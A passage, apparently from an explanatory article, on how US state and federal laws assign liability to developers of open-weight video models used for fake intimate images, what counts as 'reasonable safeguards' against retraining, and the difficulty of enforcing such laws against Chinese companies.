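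The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing and removing intimate images, not building generators. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that several criminalize creating fake intimate images but don't clearly define who counts as a creator, which could be the person who typed the request, the operator of the nudify service or the developer of the underlying model. Arkansas law is clearer because its requirement of "reasonable safeguards" explicitly applies to developers, and the wording that Kamachee and colleagues quote makes no exception for open weights.

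"Reasonable" is difficult to define because current safeguards are limited. A court could hardly expect a developer to prevent all retraining, because nobody knows how. It could more fairly ask whether the developer had filtered its data, removed what the filter missed and tested the result after retraining. Most of the ten video developers could point to little published evidence that they had taken these steps.

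American and European authorities may also struggle to enforce such laws against the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open video models. But these companies pay some attention to foreign law. MiniMax restricted H3's licence partly because regulation was unsettled.
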